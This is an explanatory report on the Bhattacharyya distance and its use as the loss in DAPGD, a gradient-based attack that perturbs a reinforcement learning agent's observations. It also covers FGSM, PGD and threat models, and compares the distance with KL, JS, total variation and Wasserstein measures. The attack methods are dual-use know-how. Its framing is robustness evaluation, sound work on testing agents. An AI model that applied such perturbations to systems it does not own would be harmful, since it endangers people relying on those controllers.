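# The Bhattacharyya distance as a measure of how far apart two policies' action distributions are

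## Policies, action distributions and observation attacks

The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two probability distributions overlap. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, it can compare the probabilities that a program gives to its possible actions in two situations. The larger the distance, the more differently the program is likely to act. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the distance to build an attack called DAPGD. The attack slightly alters what a simulated car senses, choosing the alteration to make the distance large.

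### Agents, returns and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that makes decisions, repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines the state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave parts out. For example, a car's state includes its exact position on the road, but its observation consists only of the lidar and speedometer readings.

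Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward and r₁ the next. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. Duan and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. When researchers test a trained agent, they often drop the discount and add up the rewards of an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

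A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to a probability distribution over actions. The notation π(a | o) stands for the probability of action a after observation o, and the whole set of these probabilities for one observation is the action distribution. (Many papers write s, for state, where o would be more exact.)

If the agent has a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons of a video game, the network computes a score z(a) for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

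π(a | o) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b)

The sum runs over all actions b, so the probabilities add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, and no list could hold them all. The usual choice there is a Gaussian policy, whose action distribution is a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(o), and the agent draws its action as

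a = μ(o) + σn

where σ is the standard deviation and n is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With several actions at once, say speed and steering, each has its own mean, and a covariance matrix holds the spreads. OpenAI describes two ways to set the spread. A network can compute it afresh from each observation, or training can settle on one set of values that then applies to every observation. The second kind is a fixed-covariance policy, and OpenAI's own versions of TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, produce it.

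A car's policy might output one steering command, from −1 for full left to +1 for full right. Suppose the action distribution on a straight road is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so about two thirds of the commands lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If someone tampers with the sensors, the mean might move to 0.1, while the standard deviation stays at 0.2 because the policy's covariance is fixed. The chance of steering right would then rise from 50 to 69 per cent, and the chance of a command above 0.3 would rise from about 7 to 16 per cent.

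The effect on the road depends on how the agent picks its action. A greedy agent takes the most probable action, which for a normal distribution is the mean, so the tampering changes its command from 0 to 0.1 every time. A sampling agent draws its action at random, so the tampering only tends to move its commands to the right. If one command is drawn from the original distribution and another from the shifted one, the second lies further to the left in about 36 per cent of such pairs.

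### Changing what the agent observes

An observation attack is a small, bounded change to what the agent observes, made to worsen its behaviour while the true state stays the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave this setting its standard mathematical form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In their model, the agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the next state depends on the true state and the chosen action. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The model also covers worst-case ordinary sensor error, so it is useful even when there is no attacker.

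One error can also lead to others. An image classifier that misreads a photograph gets only that answer wrong, but after a wrong turn the car must make its next decision from a different place. Perturbations in reinforcement learning therefore compound along the agent's path, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

A threat model states what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. The usual limit on change is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that an attack may make to any coordinate of the observation:

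|o′ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

where o is the clean observation and o′ the perturbed one. Mathematicians call this a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. It allows the attacker to change every sensor reading at once, provided that no single reading moves far. A budget means little without the scale of the readings: Zhang and colleagues used 1/255 for video-game pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and 0.05 to 0.075 for the normalised readings of most of their simulated walking robots. Duan and colleagues allowed 0.1 for their car.

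*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common division of attacks into white-box and black-box, based on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the policy's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but can still interact with the clean environment, and so may train a substitute policy and attack that, hoping the same attack also works on the original. DAPGD and the methods below need a network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks unless such a substitute is available. This requirement is not a problem for people testing their own agents, since they have access to the network.

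### One gradient step, and many

The basic tools come from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from a loss J, a number that the attacker wants to increase; for a classifier, J measures how wrong the answer is. The gradient of J gives, for each input coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction:

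o′ = o + ε · sign(∇J(o))

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose that the car's mean steering command is a weighted sum of 50 sensor readings, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other reading by the same amount. Each change adds 0.002 to the mean command, for a total shift of 0.1. If the attacker instead chose at random whether to raise or lower each reading, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.014.

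For a weighted sum FGSM is exact. A neural network bends, and the direction that does most harm at the clean observation may do less a little way off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient again after each:

oₖ₊₁ = Π( oₖ + α · sign(∇J(oₖ)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which puts any coordinate that has left the permitted range back on its edge. With a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.04, a reading of 0.50 might go to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, and the projection brings this last value back to 0.60. (The name says descent, although the attacker climbs: going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.)

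Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the most thorough early test of PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image clustered closely together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is good evidence that PGD makes the loss about as large as a gradient method can, at least for image classifiers. It doesn't show whether the loss is the right quantity to maximize. For a policy, that is the harder question, because the attacker cares about the return over a whole episode and the loss covers only one time step.

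### From Atari to generated scenes

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to apply FGSM to trained policies. A policy has no correct label as a classifier does, so they assumed that the agent plays well and treated its most probable action as the correct one. The loss was the cross-entropy, which grows as that action's probability falls. One of their three training algorithms, DQN, yields an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Almost any tiny change of input leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero. To get a usable gradient, they passed the value estimates through a softmax, but only for the attack.

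The experiments used four Atari games. With a budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attacks cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. This budget is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, so saving the perturbed picture in that format makes it identical to the original. Attacks computed on a substitute policy did less damage, and less still if the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they lowered the score considerably in most games.

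Some recent attacks do not use a per-coordinate budget. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise, to draw a false but plausible scene. In a driving simulator, this attack, called SHIFT, can remove the pedestrians from a crosswalk. On the Atari game Freeway, an agent with a strong defence that itself relies on a diffusion model got a reward of 29.0 under PGD with a budget of 15/255, and 10.6 under one version of SHIFT. The two attacks work under different limits, so these rewards are not directly comparable. But SHIFT's images were closer to the true ones on a standard similarity score (0.99 against 0.75, where 1 means identical), so cruder tampering is unlikely to explain its larger effect.

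### Why evaluators attack their own agents

Sun and colleagues conclude that earlier defences had looked strong because the attacks were weak. The same problem can affect any test of this kind. An evaluator wants to know how low the return can fall within the threat model, but nobody can try every permitted perturbation. The average return under one attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, which may be far lower, so a weak attack makes an agent look more robust than it is.

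In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended PPO agent for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, earned an average reward of 4,620 when not attacked. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which pushes the perturbed action distribution away from the clean one, reduced the reward by only 3 per cent, to 4,469, about the same as under random noise. With the same budget, their Robust Sarsa attack, which first learns how much return each action is likely to bring and then steers the agent towards bad ones, reduced it by 80 per cent, to 914. On another task, Humanoid, the MAD attack cut the reward from 5,271 to 1,140. No single attack is a reliable measure of robustness, so Zhang and colleagues report the lowest reward that any of their attacks achieved.

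Reward can also mislead by rising while a policy becomes less safe. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a drone task in which a larger budget raised the average return under attack from 829 to 964, but also raised the safety cost, a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, from 9 to 256.

### What should the attack make large?

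FGSM and PGD are still in regular use and accept any loss that has a gradient, and much of the difference between attacks therefore comes from the choice of loss. Huang and colleagues' cross-entropy needs a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, Duan and colleagues describe the usual practice as drawing one action each from the clean and perturbed distributions and taking the squared difference. This signal is very noisy in the steering example, where two commands drawn from the same clean distribution differ by about 0.23 on average, more than twice the shift of 0.1 that the attacker is trying to produce.

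One remedy is to compare the two distributions directly, without drawing any actions. The MAD attack did this in 2020 with the KL divergence, and DAPGD does it with the Bhattacharyya distance. Attacks can also target other parts of an agent. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and found that attacks on the agents' value estimates or internal representations could do as much harm as attacks on the action distribution. An attacker or evaluator who compares the clean and perturbed action distributions needs a measure that reduces two whole curves, one centred on 0 and the other on 0.1, to a single number.

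## Definition and properties of the Bhattacharyya distance

Let p be an agent's action distribution after the clean observation o, and q its action distribution after the perturbed observation o′. If the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is

BC(p, q) = Σ √( p(a) q(a) )

where the sum runs over all actions a. For continuous actions, p and q are probability densities, and an integral replaces the sum:

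BC(p, q) = ∫ √( p(a) q(a) ) da

The coefficient measures overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance (BD) turns it into a measure of separation by taking minus its natural logarithm:

BD(p, q) = −ln BC(p, q)

Duan and colleagues use the integral form as the loss in DAPGD. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that plan from camera images, uses the sum form for policies that choose from a list of actions by softmax.

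Each term √(p(a) q(a)) is the geometric mean of action a's probabilities under the two distributions, so it is zero if either probability is zero. For example, an action that was likely before the attack and impossible after it adds nothing to the overlap.

Suppose an agent can brake, coast or accelerate, and these actions have the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attack swaps the first two scores, which changes the probabilities to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Braking and coasting each contribute √(0.67 × 0.24), or about 0.40, to the BC, and accelerating contributes 0.09. The BC is 0.897 and the BD is 0.109.

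For softmax policies there is a shortcut that uses the scores directly. Let Z(z) be the sum of exp z(a) over all actions, which is the denominator of the softmax. If z and z′ are the clean and perturbed scores, then

BC = Z( (z + z′)/2 ) / √( Z(z) Z(z′) )

In the example, the average scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which give a Z of 9.96. The clean and perturbed scores each have a Z of 11.11, and 9.96/11.11 is again 0.897.

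### The range, and the squared Hellinger distance

The BC always lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative, because every term is a square root. To see why it cannot exceed 1, start from the square (√p(a) − √q(a))², which cannot be negative either. Expanding it and summing over all actions gives

Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))² = Σ p(a) + Σ q(a) − 2 Σ √( p(a) q(a) ) = 2 − 2 BC

since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The left side is at least 0, so the BC is at most 1. It equals 1 only if every action has the same probability under p and q, and it equals 0 only if no action is possible under both. The BD therefore runs from 0, for identical distributions, to infinity, for distributions that do not overlap at all. Swapping p and q changes nothing in the formula, so both quantities are symmetric.

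Half of the sum above is the squared Hellinger distance:

H² = ½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))² = 1 − BC

*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) includes the factor of one half, as this report does, but many other works omit it and get values twice as large. Published values are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

When two distributions are close, H² and the BD are nearly equal, because −ln(1 − x) is close to x for small x. As the overlap shrinks, the gap between them widens, because the BD keeps growing while H² never exceeds 1.

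### Bhattacharyya's angle and Kailath's logarithm

The coefficient is named after Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya, who joined the Indian Statistical Institute in 1939 after meeting the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis had proposed his own measure of the distance between populations in 1936. Bhattacharyya presented his work on the subject at the Indian Science Congress in 1942 and published a version for general probability distributions in the *Bulletin of the Calcutta Mathematical Society* in 1943. His paper on the finite case, *On a measure of divergence between two multinomial populations*, appeared in 1946, almost five years after he submitted it. Each member of a multinomial population falls into one of several categories, and a list of possible actions with their probabilities has the same form.

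Bhattacharyya's measure has a geometric meaning. Take the square root of each probability and treat the roots as the coordinates of a vector. In the three-action example, the clean vector is (0.82, 0.49, 0.30) and the perturbed one is (0.49, 0.82, 0.30). The squares of the coordinates are the probabilities themselves, which add up to 1, so both vectors have length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and here the dot product is exactly the BC. The angle

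θ = arccos BC

is the Bhattacharyya angle. It is 26 degrees in the example and can never exceed 90 degrees, since no coordinate is negative. For continuous actions the function √p takes the place of the vector.

Aherne, Thacker and Rockett (1998) reviewed this original interpretation in *The Bhattacharyya Metric as an Absolute Similarity Measure for Frequency Coded Data*, and pointed out that its derivation does not depend on the measure's better-known use, bounding the error rate of a two-class classifier.

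The logarithm seems to have been added after Bhattacharyya defined his distance. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bhattacharyya distance*, Chaudhuri warns that the distance Bhattacharyya defined is not −ln BC. The name appears in *The Divergence and Bhattacharyya Distance Measures in Signal Selection* (1967), where Kailath introduced the distance as a new measure. Duan and colleagues cite this paper for the distance.

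Kailath wanted to choose signals that a receiver would seldom confuse. The natural approach is to minimise the probability of error, but this is often hard, so engineers had used easier substitutes. He compared the BD with the usual substitute, a measure based on the KL divergence. The BD was often easier to calculate, and in the problems he tried it gave results at least as good and often better.

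DAPGD also maximises the BD as a substitute, here for the damage to the agent's return. Kailath's results do not carry over to that use, because they concern a receiver whose only task is to tell signals apart. The overlap of two distributions directly affects how well a receiver can do this, whereas a driving agent's return depends on where the car goes.

### One member of Rényi's family

The BD also belongs to a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. The Rényi divergence of order α is

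D_α(p, q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p(a)^α q(a)^(1−α)

for any positive α other than 1. Setting α to ½ turns the sum into the BC and the factor in front into −2, so the Rényi divergence of order ½ is −2 ln BC, or twice the BD. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence.

Swapping p and q generally changes the Rényi divergence, because one distribution has the exponent α and the other has 1 − α. The exponents are equal only at α = ½, which is the only order at which the divergence is symmetric (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). Their paper, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collects the main theorems about the whole family and is the source of several properties below. Any theorem that holds at order ½ also holds for the BD once both sides are halved.

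### Normal distributions

For a Gaussian policy nobody has to compute the integral numerically. Take the steering policy, whose command has standard deviation σ, and suppose that an attack moves the mean from μ₁ to μ₂. The two bell curves have the same width, and their geometric mean is a bell curve of that width too, centred halfway between them but lower. The factor by which it is lower is the BC:

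BC = exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ² )

and so

BD = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²

The two curves cross at the midpoint between the means, and the BC equals their height there divided by their peak height. In the running example, the means are 0 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The curves cross at 0.05, where both are at 96.9 per cent of their peak height. The BC is therefore 0.969, and the BD is 0.1² / (8 × 0.2²) = 0.03125.

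The ratio |μ₁ − μ₂|/σ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between the two means in units of the distributions' shared standard deviation. It is 0.5 here, because the means differ by 0.1 and σ is 0.2. The Bhattacharyya distance is one eighth of the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

The BD depends strongly on the policy's spread. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the same shift of 0.1 would be five standard deviations. The curves would cross at 4.4 per cent of their peak height, and the BD would be 3.125, a hundred times as large. But a greedy agent would move its command from 0 to 0.1 in both cases. A difference in BD between two agents may therefore reflect how randomly they act, even if the attack shifts their steering equally.

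If the spread is not fixed, an attack can change it as well as the mean. Van Erven and Harremoës give the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions with any means and variances. Setting the order to ½ and halving the result gives

BD = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ½ ln( (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2σ₁σ₂ )

The first term compares the means relative to the average of the two variances. The second compares the standard deviations and depends only on their ratio. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. If the means are equal but one standard deviation is double the other, the BD is ½ ln 1.25, or 0.112. With both standard deviations fixed at 0.2, the attacker would have to move the mean by 0.19 to get the same value.

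That change in spread would not affect a greedy agent, because its command stays at the mean. A sampling agent would steer more erratically, but without favoring either side. The two terms can also change in opposite directions. If the attack moves the mean by 0.1 and doubles the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4, the wider spread makes the same shift harder to distinguish, so the mean term is 0.0125 instead of the 0.031 it would be with no change in spread. The total is still higher, at 0.124, because the spread term increases by more than the mean term falls.

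For a fixed-covariance policy the second term is always zero, and only the mean can contribute. The table compares the examples so far.

| Change in the action distribution | BC | H² | Angle | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 to 0.1, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 14° | 0.031 |
| Mean 0 to 0.1, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.956 | 87° | 3.125 |
| Standard deviation 0.2 to 0.4, same mean | 0.894 | 0.106 | 27° | 0.112 |
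| Three actions, top two scores swapped | 0.897 | 0.103 | 26° | 0.109 |

All four columns rank the changes in the same order. This would be true for any set of changes, because H², the angle and the BD each rise whenever the BC falls. An attacker with unlimited time to search would therefore choose the same perturbation whichever of the four measures it used.

### Not a metric

The BD is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because it violates the triangle inequality. That inequality requires the distance from A to C to be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the BD between the first and second is 0.125, as is the BD between the second and third. These add up to 0.25, but the BD between the first and third is 0.5.

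The triangle inequality fails here because the mean term grows with the square of the shift. It also fails for steering commands. Two successive shifts of 0.05 have a BD of about 0.008 each, or 0.016 in total, but the full shift of 0.1 has a BD of 0.031. Adding up the BDs of many small changes to a policy may therefore greatly underestimate how far it has moved overall.

Taking the square root of the BD would fix the example, since the root grows in proportion to the shift, but it does not work for all distributions. Suppose that at a fork in the road, one driver always turns left, one tosses a coin and one always turns right. The BD between the coin-tosser and either of the others is −ln √0.5, or about 0.35. The BD between the other two is infinite because they have no action in common. The triangle inequality therefore fails with or without the square root, since an infinite distance is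 greater than the sum of two finite ones.

The Hellinger distance H satisfies the triangle inequality because it is the straight-line distance between the two square-root vectors, divided by √2. For the normal distributions with means 0, 1 and 2, H is 0.343 between each adjacent pair and 0.627 between the first and last, which is less than the sum of 0.686. The Bhattacharyya angle is also a metric, because it is the length of the shortest path between the two vectors along the surface of a sphere. For the same distributions, the angle is 28 degrees between each adjacent pair and 53 degrees between the first and last.

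### Several actions at once

The logarithm has an advantage when the agent controls more than one thing. The simulated car of Duan and colleagues takes two commands at each step, one for velocity and one for steering. If the policy draws them independently, the probability density of a pair of commands is the product of the two separate densities. The BC of the pair is then the product of the separate BCs, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

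BD(pair) = BD(velocity) + BD(steering)

Suppose that both commands have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the attack shifts both means by 0.1. Each command contributes 0.03125 to the Bhattacharyya distance, for a total of 0.0625. H² does not add across commands in this way, because it cannot exceed 1 and a sum over enough commands could.

Additivity also means the BD tends to be larger for agents with more controls. A robot with 20 joints, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a shift of 0.1, has a BD of 0.625 and a BC of 0.535, though no joint has shifted more than the car's steering. The BD per action dimension may be more informative than the total when comparing machines.

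If the policy's commands are correlated, the separate distances no longer add up to the whole. The general formula for normal distributions with mean vectors μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ is

BD = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln( det Σ̄ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) )

where Σ̄ is the average of the two covariance matrices and det stands for the determinant, which measures the overall volume of the spread. The first term is again a squared Mahalanobis distance over 8, now in several dimensions.

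When actions are correlated, the BD depends on the direction of a shift as well as its size. Suppose that the car usually speeds up when it steers right, so that the two commands have a correlation of 0.9. An attack that raises both means by 0.1 follows this pattern and gives a BD of 0.033. An attack that raises one mean by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 produces combinations that the clean policy rarely chooses, and the BD is 0.625, about 19 times as large. The second attack is not necessarily more dangerous, because the danger depends on the road.

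### Changing the units, and squashing the action

The BD does not depend on how the actions are expressed. If a steering command of 1 means 30 degrees, then the standard deviation of 0.2 is 6 degrees and the shift of 0.1 is 3 degrees. The BD is 3² / (8 × 6²), which is still 0.03125. The squared difference between two sampled actions, which other attacks use as their loss, would be 900 times as large in degrees.

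The same holds for any invertible map b = g(a) of the action, even a nonlinear one, if g has a nonzero slope everywhere. Where g stretches the axis by some factor, it divides both probability densities by that factor. Their geometric mean shrinks by the same factor, but each interval on the axis grows by that factor, so the integral is unchanged.

One such map, common in reinforcement learning, is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes the number line into the range from −1 to 1. A normal distribution can produce arbitrarily large numbers, but steering has limits, so some policies draw a number from a normal distribution and pass it through tanh. The BD is the same before and after this step, so the closed form for normal distributions still applies.

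Because of this invariance, the BD can be large even when the actions barely differ. Suppose the mean before squashing moves from 3 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The BD is 3.125, the same as for the very narrow policy above. But tanh turns 3 into 0.995 and 4 into 0.999, so the car steers almost fully to the right in both cases. An attack that maximises the BD can therefore reach a high value by pushing a command slightly closer to a limit it had almost reached.

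### Processing the action

Applying the same non-invertible map to both policies' commands, such as rounding them or clipping them to a permitted range, can reduce the BD or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. Adding random noise to the commands cannot increase it either. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this result, called the data processing inequality, for Rényi divergences of every order.

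The reason is simplest for a finite list. Suppose that two actions have probabilities p₁ and p₂ before the attack and q₁ and q₂ after it, and that an observer cannot tell them apart. Merging them replaces two terms of the BC with one, and

√( (p₁ + p₂)(q₁ + q₂) ) ≥ √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂)

so the overlap can only grow. In the steering example, an observer who sees only whether the car steers left or right sees probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent before the attack, and 31 and 69 per cent after it. The BD between these is 0.019, compared with 0.031 for the full distributions. Finer categories recover more of the difference. Dividing the commands into four bands, with boundaries at −0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, gives a BD of 0.028. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the full value is the least upper bound of everything that a finite set of categories can give.

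The inequality also applies to the environment, which turns actions into next states. An observation attack can affect the next state only through the agent's action, so the BD between the clean and perturbed next-state distributions is at most the BD between the action distributions. A small BD between the action distributions therefore limits how much the attack can change the next-state distribution in a single step. But a large BD does not guarantee a large change, because the two sets of actions may differ clearly and still leave the car in nearly the same place, as in the tanh example.

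Mixing distributions has a similar effect. Suppose the attacker alters a given observation with probability one half. The agent's overall action distribution is then the average of p and q. The BD between p and this average is at most half the BD between p and q, because the divergence is convex (another of the theorems that van Erven and Harremoës collect). In the three-action example it is 0.026, about a quarter of the original 0.109.

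### Policies that leave nothing to chance

A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same observation. If an attack changes that action, however slightly, the clean and perturbed distributions do not overlap, so the BC is 0 and the BD is infinite. For example, the BD between always steering at 0 and always steering at 0.001 is infinite, and so is the BD between always steering fully left and always steering fully right.

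Duan and colleagues therefore present DAPGD as a method for agents with stochastic policies, which involve chance. Two Gaussian action distributions always overlap, but if their means differ, the BD between them grows without limit as their spread narrows. For the shift of 0.1, the BD is 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 3 with 0.02, and over 300 with 0.002. If a greedy agent has a Gaussian policy, the BD between its action distributions is finite, but the agent uses only their means, so the BD between the commands it sends to the car is infinite whenever those means differ.

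## What sensitivity to small differences means

Duan and colleagues chose the BD for their attack partly because they consider it "sensitive to marginal changes", which would help the attack find slight but possibly critical differences between policies. They do not derive this property, and "sensitive" could mean several things. One is that the BD is large even when little has changed. A larger value would not by itself help the attack, because multiplying a measure by 1,000 makes it larger without changing which perturbation maximizes it.

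It is more useful to compare how measures rank different changes. Suppose one perturbation shifts a car's steering to the right and another makes the steering more erratic. If the Bhattacharyya distance is higher for the erratic steering and another measure is higher for the shift, the choice of measure matters. If two measures always give the same ranking, neither can detect a difference that the other misses.

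The comparison below uses four common alternatives: the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the total variation distance and the 2-Wasserstein distance. Duan and colleagues tried all of these except total variation in their attack.

### Four other measures

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of two distributions under the first of them:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) )

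For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum, as in the BC. The order of p and q matters because the average is over actions drawn from p. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). In the running example, the mean steering command moves from 0 to 0.1 and σ is 0.2, so the KL divergence is 0.125.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

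JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays the same when p and q are swapped. It is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), because m, the average of p and q, gives every action at least half the probability that either p or q gives it. It has no simple formula for normal distributions, but numerical integration gives about 0.030 for the running example.

The total variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

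TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The TV also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. In the running example, the difference is largest for a steering command above 0.05, the point where the two bell curves cross. The attack raises the probability of such a command from 40.1 to 59.9 per cent, so the TV is 0.197.

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far commands have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Model reduction of Brownian oscillators* (2023) gives the general definition, which uses couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing a pair of commands, one from p and one from q, that may depend on each other. Each coupling has an average squared gap between the two commands, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest such average. In the running example, the best coupling adds 0.1 to every clean command,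 so the distance is 0.1.

Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces this approach to a 1957 paper in which Maurice Fréchet studied a proposal by Paul Lévy. Many people in machine learning know it from the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score for image generators. For normal distributions there is a closed formula, which *Sinkhorn AutoEncoders* (2018) gives for any number of dimensions. With a single command it becomes

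W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where W is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

Definitions of these measures vary by a factor of two. For example, van Erven and Harremoës omit the factor of 1/2 from the TV, and Sason's *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) omits it from the JS divergence.

### Small changes in probability

Suppose that an attack changes the probability of each action from p(a) to p(a) + d(a), and that every d(a) is small compared with p(a). Then

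KL ≈ ½ Σ d(a)²/p(a)

BD ≈ ⅛ Σ d(a)²/p(a)

Both approximations contain the same sum, Σd²/p, where p is an action's probability and d is the small change in it. For small changes, the BD nearly equals the squared Hellinger distance, H², which is half the sum of the squared changes in √p. Each √p changes by about d/(2√p), and squaring this gives d²/(4p). Halving the sum of these terms gives a BD of about Σd²/(8p).

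In the KL divergence, the logarithm of p/(p + d) is about −d/p + d²/(2p²). Multiplying by p gives −d + d²/(2p). The −d terms sum to zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so only the squared terms remain.

For small differences, the JS divergence behaves like the BD. It averages two KL divergences, which compare p and q with the distribution m halfway between them, so the differences in each comparison are half as large. The KL divergence is approximately proportional to the square of these differences, so halving them reduces its coefficient from ½ to ⅛.

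Statisticians usually write the shared sum in terms of the Fisher information. Suppose the action distribution depends on a parameter θ, such as the mean steering command. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = Σ p(a) · ( slope of ln p(a) as θ changes )²

and it measures how strongly the distribution reacts to the parameter. If θ changes by a small amount δ, the sum Σ d²/p is about I(θ)δ². The KL divergence is then about ½ I(θ)δ² and the BD about ⅛ I(θ)δ². Van Erven and Harremoës give the general rule: for a Rényi divergence of order α, the factor in front is α/2. At order ½ this is ¼, and the BD is half of the divergence at that order.

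With several parameters, the Fisher information becomes a matrix and I(θ)δ² becomes the quadratic form δᵀI(θ)δ. The ratio of four between the KL divergence and the BD stays the same.

The approximation improves as the change shrinks. Under smoothness conditions, *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) bounds the error for the squared Hellinger distance by a term proportional to the cube of δ. Halving δ therefore reduces the bound to an eighth of its size but the main term only to a quarter.

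The three-action agent from the previous section gives braking, coasting and accelerating scores of 2, 1 and 0. If an attack raises the braking score to 2.1, the KL divergence is 0.00110 and the BD is 0.00027, a ratio of 4.02. Swapping the original braking and coasting scores is a much bigger change, with a KL divergence of 0.421 and a BD of 0.109, but the ratio is still 3.87.

For small changes, then, the BD ranks perturbations in the same order as the KL and JS divergences, except when two perturbations are almost tied. It shows no special ability to detect slight differences, even though this is the range where such an ability should appear.

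For small shifts in the mean, the total variation (TV) distance is roughly proportional to the shift, while the BD is proportional to its square. If an attack shifts the mean steering command by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the TV distance falls to about a tenth, from 0.197 to 0.020, and the BD falls to a hundredth, from 0.031 to 0.0003. If sensitivity meant giving a large value for a small change, the BD would be less sensitive than the TV distance.

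### Policies with a fixed covariance

For a fixed-covariance policy, the relationship between the KL divergence and the BD is exact at any size of shift. Let Δ be the Mahalanobis distance between the clean and perturbed means. Then

KL = Δ²/2 = 4 BD

In the running example, the KL divergence of 0.125 is four times the BD of 0.03125. Swapping p and q makes no difference here because the formula contains only the squared distance between the means.

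Total variation and the JS divergence also depend only on Δ and increase with it, though they are not fixed multiples of the BD. Like the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, they are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio q/p. *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (Nielsen and Okamura, 2022) builds on Ali and Silvey's 1966 finding that between two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, every f-divergence is an increasing function of the Mahalanobis distance.

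Suppose that a robot draws 20 joint commands from a normal distribution, and an attack shifts only the mean vector. After rescaling so that the joints are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the two densities changes only along the line between their means. The comparison therefore reduces to two one-dimensional normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and Δ.

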